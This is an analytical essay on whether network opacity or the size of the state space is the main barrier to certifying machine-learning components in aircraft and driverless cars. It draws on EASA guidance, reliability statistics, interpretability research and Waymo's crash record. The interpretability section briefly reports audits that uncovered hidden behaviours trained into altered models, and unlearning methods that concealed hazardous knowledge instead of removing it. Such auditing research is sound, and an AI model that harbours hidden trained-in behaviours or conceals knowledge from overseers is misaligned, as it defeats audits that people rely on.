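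This is the best reason to regard opacity as the main obstacle, but it applies mostly to the highest levels. For a major failure condition, which corresponds to Level C, the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Ten copies running continuously can accumulate 10⁵ hours in 14 months. An assessor who wanted better than even odds would need several times as many hours, but the test programme would still be realistic.

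The third step, from testing to examination, follows only if tests and examination of the design are the only sources of evidence. Developers can also offer evidence about how they chose the data and ran the training, and designers can surround a network with simpler components that limit the damage it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second course, so they accept most of the argument but not its conclusion. They want to trust the learned component as little as possible and rely instead on conventionally engineered "guards". They admit that this plan has a weakness, because a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the other vehicles and may need machine learning to do it.

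**Examining the weights.** The case for opacity relies on the claim that nobody can examine a network's weights to learn how it will behave on untested inputs. Developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, so, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, its inner workings "do not support the understanding required for justified confidence". For a network with millions or billions of weights, the claim is hard to dispute if "examine" means that a person reads the design and follows it. The claim is false if a mathematical proof also counts, because researchers have proved properties of small networks. The argument switches between these two meanings. Because testing is limited, an assessor needs some way of learning about untested inputs, and a proof would be enough. But the evidence that nobody can examine the weights is mostly evidence that nobody can read them. A defender of the argument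 would also have to show that proofs are out of reach for the networks that matter.

### A network with one input

Tambon and colleagues have an example in which a readable component succeeds and an opaque one fails. Two programmers must each produce a component that computes the sine of any number. One writes code by hand and starts with the first five terms of a standard series:

sin(*x*) ≈ *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

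In testing, an input of 6 gives 7.029, although a sine can never exceed 1. The programmer checks the terms, sees that the last one has become too large and realises that this will happen with any large input. The series also has a known error bound of |*x*|¹¹/11!. Since the sine function repeats every 2π, the programmer can fix the problem by subtracting multiples of 2π until the input lies between −π and π, where the error is never more than about 0.007.

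The other programmer trains a network on examples between −4π and 4π. This network also produces some outputs beyond 1, but the programmer cannot tell from the weights what causes them. There is no formula for the error either, so the programmer trains ten networks separately and uses the differences between their outputs as a warning sign. These differences tend to be larger where the error is larger, but there is no principled way to choose a cut-off, and all ten networks can give the same wrong answer. The programmer has no grounds for trusting the network beyond 4π, where there were no training examples. Tambon and colleagues conclude that this programmer cannot certify the component, even for such a simple task.

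They say they exaggerated the contrast, and they credit the handwritten code's success partly to the single input and the well-understood mathematics. The example is also weaker evidence against opacity as the main obstacle than it looks. The hand coder knows that the sine function repeats, but under the rules of the exercise the other programmer does not. A programmer who knew this could put the same subtraction step in front of the network, so that it received only inputs within its training range. Another line of code could keep the output between −1 and 1. The programmer would still lack a limit on the network's error between the training examples.

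A computer can find that limit by brute force. A 32-bit input has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A program can run the network on each one, compare the output with a trusted sine routine and record the largest difference. At a million values a second, this takes 72 minutes. Almost half of the values lie outside the training range, so without the subtraction step the network would probably fail, and the program would list the inputs where it did. With the step, it might well pass. The assessor would then know, without reading any weights, what the frozen network does with every input it can receive, which is more than anyone knows about most conventional flight software.

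Such a network would still break the rules on low-level requirements and traceability, but the assessor would already have the confidence those rules exist to provide. Opacity is therefore no great obstacle when a computer can try every input and there is a reliable way to check the answers. The argument from opacity relies on the claim that tests cannot supply the evidence, which is a claim about the number of inputs. With two 32-bit inputs, the same check would take about 585,000 years, and the ACAS Xu network has five inputs. For components like that, it matters again whether anybody can examine the design.

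The example also makes faults in a network look harder to diagnose than they sometimes are. Tambon and colleagues describe a study of TaxiNet, a taxiing network that had to bring an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and keep it there. In a flight simulator, 55.2% of runs met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft strayed from the centreline completely. The researchers studied the failed runs and found that clouds and shadows misled the network and that it performed badly at intersections. After they retrained it to address these problems, 86% of runs met the requirement and 0.5% left the runway. A 14% failure rate is still far too high for certification, but the researchers traced failures to weather and runway layout, which are causes engineers can address.

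### Why EASA asks for explanations

EASA's *Concept Paper*, which previews what the agency is likely to expect from applicants, describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. The agency defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Because the suitable detail and timing depend on the audience, EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability.

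Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. They want to:

- establish causal relationships between the model's inputs and outputs;
- find the model's limits and help to fix it;
- expose undesirable bias in the data or the model;
- identify and explain errors, or poor performance in some areas of the input space;
- support certification, oversight, analysis in service and accident investigation.

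Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need to trust the system to the right degree, anticipate what it will do and understand what it has done. They may have only seconds, and details of the model's inner workings would not help them.

Only some of these reasons support the argument from opacity. A good explanation of one output may be enough for an investigator, who has one accident to account for. But an authority deciding on approval has to consider all the outputs nobody has seen yet, and explanations of individual outputs help only if the reasons carry over to new cases. Wanting to find areas of poor performance is as much a response to the size of the input space as to opacity, because it is a way to decide where to test.

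EASA also does not go as far as calling opacity the main obstacle. It wants applicants to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable, and one part of its framework deals with the risk that remains when they can't. For now, it will not accept components trained by supervised learning at Levels A or B. It cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted methods for some of the most demanding objectives, which are broader reasons than opacity.

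### Whether explanations are true of the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, but an unfaithful one can easily be convincing. Suppose most pedestrians in a camera network's training pictures were on zebra crossings, and the network came to rely on the stripes. An explanation that the network had recognised a pair of legs would sound reasonable, and an assessor who believed it would expect the network to work on an unmarked road. Researchers can check faithfulness by using an explanation to predict the network's output in new cases, or by changing the part the explanation refers to and seeing whether the output changes as it should.

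The newest evidence of this kind concerns single neurons, mostly in language models. Language models are very different from flight controls, but the results bear directly on whether people can understand a trained network. For years most researchers thought they could not read a network neuron by neuron. One famous neuron, from a network that classified pictures, fired for cats' faces but also for car bonnets and grilles. The usual theory was that networks with too few neurons represent unrelated concepts in the same ones. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the network's activity in more readable units. This is awkward for an assessor, because the second model is also a learned component and somebody would have to show that it represents the original correctly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse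 in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the units of a sparse autoencoder, so the second model may be unnecessary.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

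The result closest to the camera network concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same training data, and could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. If this holds for pedestrian detectors too, opacity depends partly on how engineers design the network, and an authority could reasonably ask for a design that is easier to interpret.

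A neuron with one main function can still behave unexpectedly. Cammarata describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is easy to see afterwards, but nobody would have predicted it from the label "detects iy". An assessor looking for unintended behaviour would care about these offshoots, and about the few per cent of poles that nobody can explain.

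Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons are faithful. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then received only the description:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy, against random text |
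| Simulate the neuron's output, word by word, where it fires strongly | Made good 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger firing than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

A token is a word or part of a word. These results are good by the standards of the field, and the last is especially persuasive because the judge had to produce something new. They are much less impressive for certification, because random text is an easy comparison and 5% of the predictions were still wrong. The simulation also covered only strong firing, so weak firing, where Cammarata finds many of the looser associations, is largely untested.

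Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view using a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The existing automated description of when that neuron fires does not mention John, so a reviewer who relied on it would have missed what the neuron does.

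### What an assessor could use

Inspecting neurons could already help an assessor search for specific faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing altered models with the originals, neuron by neuron, helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours that someone had trained into the altered models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tests based on requirements are bad at finding either problem. The same approach might help a manufacturer compare a retrained network with the approved version. However, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

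Finding one hidden behaviour is much easier than showing that there are no others, which would require the descriptions to hold in situations that nobody has examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts the results came from and whether the explanations would still predict behaviour on nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns new to the model. A certification authority would have to ask whether explanations of a runway detector still predict its behaviour in unfamiliar light. If engineers can check explanations only on familiar inputs, the explanations will miss the same problems as the tests they were meant to supplement.

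The number of neurons a reviewer would have to examine is also an obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a reviewer would need about 4,800 hours to examine those the largest model uses on a single token, and would still have to work out how they combine. A network for a car or an aircraft could be far smaller, which makes a full review more plausible, but nobody has yet carried one out to the standard that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

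Two leading research teams have turned to more immediate goals. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly described Anthropic's team shifting from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. This work is useful for safety once a system is in service, but an authority deciding whether to approve a Level A component would still lack the near-complete understanding that classical assurance requires.

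## The case for state-space size as the main obstacle

A computer can check the one-input sine network on all 4.3 billion possible inputs, so nobody has to read its weights. Few useful components have so few possible inputs. People who regard size as the main obstacle argue that testing every case could replace understanding, but that this is never possible in practice. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a case, and on whether testers want to try every case or only estimate how often the component fails.

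### What there is to count

The input space is the set of all inputs a component can receive at one moment. The collision-avoidance network takes five numbers as input. Testing 100 values of each gives 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, cases, which a computer running a million a second will finish in under three hours. But this grid leaves out the values in between. If each input is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million values, each between 0 and 255, so there are about 10^(15,000,000) possible images.

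A component's internal state is the information it keeps from earlier inputs. A frozen network that processes each image separately keeps none, but a tracker that stores every pedestrian's position and speed from the last frame can respond differently to the same image on two occasions.

The state space also includes sequences of events in the surroundings. If another aircraft can turn left, turn right or fly straight each second, a one-minute encounter has 3⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10²⁸. The network's advice changes the encounter too, because a pilot who turns left will face different situations from one who turns right.

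The figure for images is less meaningful than it looks, because nearly all of those images are random speckle that no camera will ever record. The number of realistic road scenes is far smaller, though nobody can list or count them. Once the state space passes a fairly small size, making it larger also has no effect on whether a tester can try every case. An icon of 8 by 8 black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ versions, as many as there are cases in the two-input sine check, which would take 585,000 years. Trying every case is therefore already impractical for the icon, as it is for a photograph.

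### The Air Force study

The US Air Force spent a year studying what makes autonomous systems hard to certify, and held separate workshops with industry, universities and government agencies. The report is Clark, Kearns and colleagues' *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, the study found four enduring problems:

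- **State-space explosion.** The system may give different outputs for the same input over time, especially if it keeps learning, so nobody can search or test all its possible decisions.
- **Unpredictable environments.** The system has to respond to events that nobody programmed it for, which makes the explosion worse.
- **Emergent behaviour.** Adaptive systems may behave in ways nobody intended, and engineers do not know how to design tests that would reveal this.
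- **Human-machine communication.** Operators and the system must hand control back and forth, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows in advance how the system will behave.

Two of the four problems concern the number of situations. Opacity is not listed separately, although it contributes to the problem of emergent behaviour. This gives the argument from size some support, but not much, because the study covered autonomous systems in general and part of its first problem disappears when developers freeze a network. The study's proposed remedies were mathematical proof during development, to reduce the need for tests, and checks that restrain the system while it runs. Neither would make the state space smaller, but proof would let engineers draw conclusions about cases they had not tested.

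### Trying every case

An ordinary program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Authorities routinely approve code like this, so having too many cases to test cannot by itself prevent certification.

The program's structure makes the difference because it lets testers draw conclusions about inputs they have not tried. For example, a program that finds the larger of two numbers might return *a* if *a* is greater than *b*, and *b* otherwise. Three tests are enough, one with *a* larger, one with *b* larger and one with the two equal. A reviewer can see that the program does the same thing for every pair in which *a* is larger, so one test covers all of those pairs.

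If somebody trains a network to do the same job from examples, it might pass a million tests and still fail on a pair that lies between two of them, because the tester does not know which inputs the network treats alike. Not all networks have this problem. The larger of *a* and *b* equals *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*), so an engineer could build the function by hand from a single rectified neuron and one addition. Anyone could read that network, and the same three tests would be enough.

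The large number of cases is therefore a problem only when nobody can analyse the component well enough to infer its behaviour in untested cases from its behaviour in tested ones. The argument from opacity was also incomplete, because it needed the premise that there were too many inputs to try. As claims about exhaustive coverage, the two arguments depend on each other.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think that engineers can, with effort, build conventional systems of ultra-high reliability because specifications and requirements are available. They consider this unlikely for learned models, which lack specifications and come from a complex learning process. They do not cite the number of inputs as a reason.

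In their account, size also limits proof. Methods that prove a network's output will not change under small disturbances can handle only a limited number of neurons, or of inputs that vary at once. Conventional verification tools already struggle with programs of several thousand lines. If proof is to replace exhaustive testing, a large input space is an obstacle to proof too, and a photograph is harder to handle than an icon.

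### Estimating a failure rate instead

Testers who accept a statistical estimate do not have to try every case. They can run the component in realistic conditions, count the failures and work out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

Suppose a component fails at a rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it gets through one hour is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *t* hours is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pt*). If the testers see no failures in *t* hours, either the rate is below *p* or they have been lucky, and the chance of luck that good is at most e^(−*pt*). To claim with confidence *C* that the rate is below *p*, they need that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for the time gives

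*t* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the testers need about 3/*p* hours without a failure:

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 copies running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 342 years |

The formula for the required number of test hours does not include the size of the state space. A camera network with 10 to the power of 15 million possible inputs therefore needs no more test hours than a thermostat if both have to meet the same target. Similarly, a random poll of a thousand people has about the same margin of error in a large country as in a small one.

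Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong, where an input's probability is how often it will turn up in use. A network could fail on an enormous number of speckled images and still have an error of practically zero, because no camera will ever produce them. But a network that fails in only one situation, such as low sun on a wet road, could have a serious error rate.

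The obstacle in the bottom row of the table is the reliability target. Hand-written software faces the same obstacle, and the best-known papers on the subject are about such software. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Direct testing takes far too long, and reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix faults, do not remove the need for that testing.

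Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because programmers may make the same mistakes, and checking by experiment that joint failures are this rare would take the billion hours of testing that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

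Littlewood and Strigini published a similar argument in the same year. They also considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and thought that combining them would help but not close the gap. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence laboratory Dstl, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

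This half of the case from size therefore proves less than its supporters need. Testing would take too long to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for any software, learned or not, whatever the size of its input space. But a fleet can demonstrate 10⁻⁵, the limit for a major failure condition, in weeks or months.

### The same sum for cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars, using miles instead of hours. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

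A record with no deaths at all is the best case. Real cars will be involved in some, and the testers will then want to estimate the rate. If they observe *x* deaths, their uncertainty is about 1.96/√*x* as a share of the estimate. Getting it down to 20% takes 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that driverless cars are better than people takes longer still:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
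|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, a rate no worse than people's | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If driverless cars caused 5% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, the distance needed would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". But a large fleet could drive the distances in the injury and crash columns. The number of possible road scenes is the same for all three columns, so the distances differ only because some events are rarer than others.

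### Where size comes back

The formula works only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. Peter Bishop remarked on a system-safety mailing list that a hundred cars could, in one year, drive the million or so miles needed to test for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that they drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A million miles on dry suburban roads would provide little evidence about safety in a city centre in the rain. Testers have no list of road scenes to sample from, as pollsters do with a register of voters. They have to drive and hope that the sample is fair, then repeat the testing when the cars move to a city with different weather or driving habits.

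The software also has to stay the same throughout testing. If testers find a fault after 200,000 hours and the developer retrains the network, those hours were spent testing a different network. The developer might reasonably argue that the two networks are similar enough for the old evidence to count. That argument is much weaker for a retrained network than for corrected handwritten code, more because of opacity than size. An engineer can often show that a correction to handwritten code affects only one function, whereas retraining may change any of the weights.

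Size also matters when developers want to reduce the failure rate, not just measure it. Suppose a car has 10,000 different weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a billion miles. Together they cause one failure every 100,000 miles. Ten million miles of testing will reveal about 100 failures, nearly all with different causes. Fixing all of those causes lowers the failure rate by only about 1%. A second car with ten weaknesses, each causing a failure once in a million miles, would have the same overall failure rate, so a formula based only on the number of failures would give the same result for both. But the same test would reveal each of the second car's weaknesses about ten times, and fixing them would remove the problem.

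This is the most convincing form of the argument from size. It depends on how many rare situations can go wrong separately, not on the number of possible inputs. Analysability would help here too, because a developer who understood why the car failed might find that hundreds of the weaknesses had a common cause and fix them together.

### Ways to test less

Kalra and Paddock list several methods that could supplement road tests, including simulation, scenario tests and accelerated tests. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly recommends adversarial tests, continuous tests and run-time safeguards.

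Testers can sort situations into classes, such as "child crosses from the right at dusk", and test a few members of each. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, built test scenarios by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own driving system in their place in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for situations that are dangerous for people, but a learned system may also fail in situations that people find easy, and a set of human crashes contains few of those.

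**Combinatorial coverage.** Suppose a tester describes road scenes by 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, glare and a pedestrian carrying something large. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If a fault depends on at most two conditions, the tester needs only to cover every pair in all four of its settings, and eight well-chosen tests can do that for all 190 pairs at once. The principle is easiest to see with three conditions, where four tests do the work of eight:

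| Test | Rain | Dark | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of settings. These tests would miss the fault that appears only with rain, darkness and glare together, so testers who worry about such faults cover every set of three or four conditions, which takes more tests.

Both methods assume that one member of a class can represent the others. For handwritten code, a reviewer can often confirm this by checking that every member follows the same path through the program. For a camera network, "rain, dark, no glare" covers a huge variety of images, and the network may recognise a pedestrian in one and miss the same pedestrian a step further left. Eight tests would cover every pair of conditions, but an assessor would learn little about the images from them. Developers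 of obstacle detection for trains have tried to justify such classes in more detail.

**Accelerated rare-event simulation.** Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can skip them. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car is allowed to hit such a pedestrian no more than once in 100 million miles. The car must avoid at least 99 out of 100 of these pedestrians. Showing this on the road with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a collision. A simulator that stages the event every time needs only 300 collision-free runs. More refined methods, known as importance sampling, make dangerous events more common without staging them every time, then correct the results for the higher frequency. If the simulator makes sudden lane changes a thousand times as common as they are on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a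 crash.

In this example, simulating even a thousand kinds of event would take only 300,000 runs. But estimating how often each event occurs still requires data from real roads. Simulated images must also affect the network as real ones would, which is much harder to ensure than for the five numerical inputs of the collision-avoidance network. And the simulator can test only events that somebody thought of or that it can generate itself, so these methods make only the known part of the state space manageable. Kalra and Paddock warn that, even with all the alternatives, it may not be possible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it.

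### The record of driverless taxis

Companies have now driven far enough to put some of these calculations to use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
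|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. The researchers read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

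The two analyses differ on individual cities. The institute found a smaller advantage in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%) or Los Angeles (71%), according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, the advantage is largest in San Francisco, at 90%. Waymo counts a different kind of crash and also adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The overall advantage is large enough to hold despite such differences in method, but the exact percentages depend on them.

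Another doubt is that empty cars have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. The airbag row shows the same reduction as the injury row, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

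This record is good evidence that size alone does not prevent anyone from measuring safety. The cars have met more kinds of scene than any tester could list, and their rate of injury crashes can still be measured fairly precisely. The record is much weaker evidence for the claims that certification at the highest levels requires. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, even though its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. That figure was the minimum for a fleet with no deaths, measured against a national rate that includes motorways. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and its cities have no appreciable snow.

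At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. If there had been no serious crashes in that time, the formula would support a claim of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour, nearly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The record also covers the whole car, including its other sensors and the remote staff who advise it in unusual situations, so it does not give a failure rate for any one network.

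Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them up would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it relies on a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. The pooled figures are therefore evidence about how well the company develops its software, and only indirect evidence about the version now on the road. To test a single version over 275 million miles, a fleet that drove five million miles a week would need more than a year, and the developer could not change the software during that time.

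## How surveys and expert reviews rank the two

The arguments for opacity and for size depend on each other, so it is hard to settle by reasoning alone which is the greater obstacle. Borg and colleagues collected opinions on the question in a 2018 paper, followed by a journal version in 2019. As part of SMILE, a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo's car and truck companies, they gathered evidence from published papers, industry workshops and a survey of practitioners in 2017. The different kinds of evidence gave different answers.

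### Sixty-four papers

Borg and colleagues started with 14 papers and followed citations to earlier and later work for four rounds, ending with 64 papers. Each paper had to deal with verification or safety analysis of a machine-learning system in an autonomous machine such as a car or an aircraft. Twenty-nine of them appeared between 2002 and 2007 and were mostly about neural networks in flight controllers that adapt in the air. Another 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016 and were mostly about cars.

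They then sorted the difficulties that these papers reported into seven categories. They defined state-space explosion as "challenges related to the very large size of the input space", and transparency as "challenges originating in the black-box nature of the ML system". These correspond closely to size and opacity, although their idea of size leaves out internal states and sequences of events. The table shows how many challenges of each kind they found, along with results from the later survey:

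| Category | Challenges in the papers | Median importance in the survey, out of 5 | Missing answers, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Robustness | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Requirements specification | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Test specification | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Transparency | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Systems engineering | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Adversarial attacks | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Size ranks first in the papers, with six challenges to two for transparency. But all 21 challenges come from only eight of the 64 papers, with the six about size coming from four papers and the two about transparency from two. The sorting also involved some judgement. The Air Force study is one of the eight, and "state-space explosion" is the first problem on its list, yet Borg and colleagues did not count it under size. Counting it would have increased the lead for size, but a ranking based on so few papers could easily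 change if somebody else sorted the challenges.

The solutions proposed in the same papers reverse the order. Those aimed at a particular challenge most often addressed transparency, with state-space explosion second. One plausible reason is that researchers work on problems they think they can solve, and nobody can reduce the number of situations that occur in the world. Another is that the labels overlap. The most common kind of solution was formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, and a proof about untested inputs helps with both problems. No solution addressed requirements specification, even though the papers reported more challenges there than for transparency.

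### Six workshops and 49 practitioners

The project also held six workshops with people from the Swedish car industry. Much of the discussion used the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. If it misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if it reports one that isn't there, the car may brake hard and be struck from behind. The participants wanted the camera to avoid both mistakes at dusk, in rain and in sun glare. They called this robustness, which came up in most of the discussions. The formal definition concerns whether a component works correctly with "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", but the participants usually meant something closer to "something you can trust".

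The survey followed in July and August 2017. Of the 49 people who answered, 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace, and most of the rest were in rail, the process industry or government. They rated each challenge from "not at all" to "extremely" important. Robustness came first again, and 29 of the 49 called it extremely important. Every other challenge, including state-space explosion and transparency, had a median of 4, or "moderately important", so the survey does not rank one of the two above the other.

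Robustness ranking first doesn't settle much either, because robustness is a goal that both size and opacity can keep engineers from reaching. A camera may fail at dusk because its training pictures covered too few evenings, which is a problem of size, and its developers may not foresee the failure because they cannot interpret the network, which is a problem of opacity. Borg and colleagues call for a study of what the industry means by "robustness".

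The practitioners thought simulated test cases were the most promising remedy, and 18 of the 49 called them extremely promising. The preference was slight, since formal methods had the same median score of 4. Simulation lets engineers try more situations without helping them understand the network better, so this preference is weak evidence that size is the more pressing problem in practice.

### What a correlation of 0.91 can support

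The ratings for state-space explosion and transparency had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.91. This measure compares the order in which two sets of ratings place the respondents. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Respondents who thought size especially important therefore nearly always thought the same of transparency. Borg and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are closely connected in large neural networks.

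The correlation does not show that the two matter equally. If four people rate transparency 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rate size 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is exactly 1 even though all four think transparency matters more. It also does not show that one obstacle causes the other, or that solving one would solve both.

Some respondents may simply give high ratings to everything. That is probably not the whole explanation, because it would raise the correlation between every pair of challenges, and the only other pair that Borg and colleagues single out, requirements and test specification, reached 0.71. Knowledge of machine learning is another possible cause. People who knew more about it tended to give higher ratings both to transparency (a correlation of 0.61) and to size (0.54). The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what would remain among people with equal knowledge:

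(0.91 − 0.61 × 0.54) / √((1 − 0.61²) × (1 − 0.54²)) ≈ 0.87

Knowledge therefore explains little of the connection, if the three published figures are sound.

The missing answers are a more serious worry. Borg and colleagues report 12 for state-space explosion and 11 for transparency, including people who answered "I don't know". Between 26 and 37 people rated both challenges, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Borg and colleagues do not explain how they treated the missing answers when they calculated the correlations. If they scored "I don't know" as zero, people unfamiliar with both terms would have raised the correlation, and knowledge of machine learning would have appeared to go with higher ratings.

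The sample is also weak. Borg and colleagues used convenience sampling, inviting people connected with the project and advertising in LinkedIn groups. Of the 49 respondents, 38 worked mainly in Europe, none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it. Borg and colleagues announce a discussion of threats to validity in the journal version but do not include one. Few respondents were in a position to judge how size and opacity are connected in a network, so the correlation is poor evidence on that question, though it is reasonable evidence that this group of safety engineers saw the two as parts of one problem.

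### Sixteen comments

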